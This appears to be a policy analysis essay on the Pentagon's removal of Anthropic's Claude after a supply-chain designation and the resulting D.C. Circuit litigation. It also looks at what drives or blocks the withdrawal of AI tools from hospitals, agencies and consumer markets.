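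Suppose a company sells mapping software under a licence that forbids using it to choose targets. It has openly told the customer about the limit, but it could build the limit into its next version, and on the majority's reading the Pentagon could call that manipulation. The secretary would still have to tie the risk to national security, but the court gives him wide deference on that question.

The ruling could also matter when a developer wants to withdraw a model for safety reasons. The majority read "deny" to mean simply declining to grant or allow something, which might cover a company that refused to supply a version it considered dangerous. No court has ruled on such a case, and the Pentagon would have good reason to want a dangerous model gone, but a cautious company might hesitate to withdraw one.

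On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", that the secretary skipped required notice, that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions on due process, and that the judges overlooked direct evidence of retaliation. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

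### Dropping a supplier and punishing it

The two courts agree that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. Lin wrote that it is free to choose its AI supplier, and her final order doesn't bar it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. Courts give the government more freedom to respond to what its contractors say when it acts as a buyer. Lin objected to the ban because it covered every agency and every defence contractor's private business, which in her view went beyond the government's role as a customer and used its power to govern.

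For now, the Pentagon can drop Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. It can't forbid them to use Claude for payroll or civilian customers, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to do so. Other agencies can use Claude if they choose. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the Section 4713 order as binding unless a court or the agency changes it.

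These limits protect the supplier and only incidentally its users. HHS staff got Claude back because Anthropic's rights had been violated, not because the department needed the tool. If an agency decided for its own reasons to stop using all chatbots, no company could easily claim that it had been punished for its opinions. The case would offer little help to a clinic or benefits office that wanted to keep its AI.

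### Who defends continued use

The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil-liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. It lists only one brief supporting the government. TechNet, CCIA and two other trade bodies also supported Anthropic, filing jointly as Industry Trade Associations (2026). Their member companies had a direct interest, since any of them could face the same treatment. Trade groups told Lin that members had seen contracts ended and "workflows thrown into disarray", and that some had to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

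This support didn't keep Claude in Maven, though the hope of a court victory may have delayed its removal. Pentagon staff could delay the order by replacing Claude slowly, but they couldn't cancel it, so the people who most valued the tool seem to have had little say in the decision.

Agencies that have lost staff have a stronger reason to defend AI. Nextgov/FCW reported in August 2025 that, according to the federal chief information officer, the Trump administration hoped AI could make up for staffing losses. One small example is the Pentagon research team that used GenAI.mil to write its report to Congress after losing colleagues. A manager there who gave up the chatbot would have to ask for new staff, which would mean admitting that the cuts had gone too far. That makes withdrawal politically awkward even if the software costs almost nothing to replace.

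The average AI scribe costs more than it brings in, so billing revenue should lead only some hospitals to resist a withdrawal, mainly those where billing has risen most. Clinicians who feel less exhausted with a scribe have a reason to resist that applies more widely. They are also hard to overrule, because a hospital can replace a scribe more easily than doctors who leave.

In Medicare's WISeR pilot, companies use AI to review requests for treatment. Doctors, hospitals and many patients dislike the pilot and would lose little if it ended. It continued through its troubled first months because the government wanted it and the contractors were paid to run it. Its critics may still succeed, since Georgetown CHIR described the pilot as facing potential repeal after a GAO finding. WISeR suggests that an AI system can have political protection even when switching it off would cause little disruption.

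### Who wants AI out, or under tighter control

Organised opposition to AI in public services mostly targets particular uses. In April 2024, nurses protested at Kaiser Permanente in San Francisco against untested AI in patient care. In November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, alleging that it used an AI scribe to record appointments without proper consent. If such lawsuits succeed, hospitals are more likely to change their consent forms than to give up scribes.

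Insurers have a financial reason to oppose AI scribes that raise bills, but they can respond by paying less, as Cigna does for some visits, without anyone switching off the software. Lower payments make scribes less profitable, which could eventually lead a hospital to cancel one.

Privacy groups can end up on either side of a dispute over withdrawing AI. EFF, which obtained the records of WISeR's refusals, also signed a brief supporting Anthropic. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) asked the D.C. Circuit for permission to support Anthropic. One of the limits at stake was a ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, so defending Anthropic also meant defending a restriction on AI.

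In an older Dutch case, opponents ended the government's use of SyRI, a system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud. Privacy groups sued, joined by the country's largest trade union federation. In February 2020 a court in The Hague found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using it. SyRI was far simpler than a frontier model. It also harmed people who could find allies and go to court, whereas a patient whose visit note contains an error may never find out.

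### Rules that can force a withdrawal

The broadest American rule, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, gave agencies until April 2026 to add safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. The safeguards include testing, human oversight, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal.

The exceptions are wide. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB and can revoke it. But the more work an agency has built around a system, the easier it is to argue that a safeguard would obstruct critical operations. The Pentagon applied similar logic when it exempted mission-critical work that had no alternative to Claude. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, so it couldn't have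 forced Maven to stop.

There is no clear public case of an agency switching off a working system because of the April 2026 deadline. Some agencies may have done so quietly, but an agency had little reason to if it could remove the high-impact label or grant a waiver instead.

NHS England acted more directly on scribes, warning NHS organisations in June 2025 that some widely used products didn't meet its standards and put patients' safety and data at risk. Hospitals and GP practices still had to decide what to do, and it isn't clear how many switched off a scribe as a result. In the survey of GPs two months later, just over half were using a scribe or intended to start soon, so the warning doesn't seem to have deterred many. Medical device rules offer little help either, because they don't cover basic scribes.

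Illinois has gone furthest in healthcare. Its 2025 law bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients, and bars therapists from relying on AI treatment plans they haven't reviewed. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need a client's written consent before recording a session for these purposes.

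The Illinois law did affect a product people were using. The makers of Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support, blocked new users in the state and urged them to complain to their legislators. But Ash was a consumer app, and the law did not restrict clinics' AI scribes. The law was also easier to pass because licensed therapists had reason to support it, while the people who would lose the app were scattered.

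Other states mostly regulate how clinicians use AI. Texas requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to tell patients and to review the records it produces. California requires a notice on patient health messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them first. Neither law directs a hospital to switch off an AI scribe. They may make withdrawal less likely, since a hospital can point to its compliance when someone complains about the tool.

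### Consumer products can disappear faster

A company can withdraw a consumer AI product from everyone without asking its customers, and a regulator can force a withdrawal. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until late April. Few hospitals or ministries had built services around ChatGPT by then, and the regulator didn't need their agreement.

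More people can block a withdrawal when a public body uses the AI. To remove an AI scribe, a hospital may need agreement from its managers, clinical safety officer, lawyers and the doctors who use it. An agency may have to follow contract rules and explain the decision to a legislature. On military networks, the developer may be unable to turn its model off, so if Anthropic had found a dangerous fault in Claude, it would have had to persuade the Pentagon to act.

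Consumer protests sometimes work. OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, who had no contract guaranteeing them the model, because it wanted to keep their subscriptions. Pentagon staff who preferred Claude had no similar leverage over Hegseth, which suggests that institutional users are not always better protected than consumers.

### What the wartime order tested

Claude lost its place at the Pentagon even though staff liked it, troops were using it in a war, and the Pentagon at first had no approved substitute on its classified networks. This happened because one official had the authority to remove it, a political reason to accept the disruption, and other companies eager to replace it.

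Hegseth removed Claude because its maker insisted on limits, not because he wanted the Pentagon to use less AI. In a January 2026 memo, he had mocked "utopian idealism" about responsible AI and ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". An order to stop using language models in targeting, perhaps after a strike on the wrong building, would have the opposite aim. Commanders who wanted speed could resist it, as could Palantir and every model company hoping for military business. Congress would have a say too, because Maven now has its own place in the budget. No defence secretary has yet tried to give such an order, and the removal of Claude doesn't show whether it would succeed.
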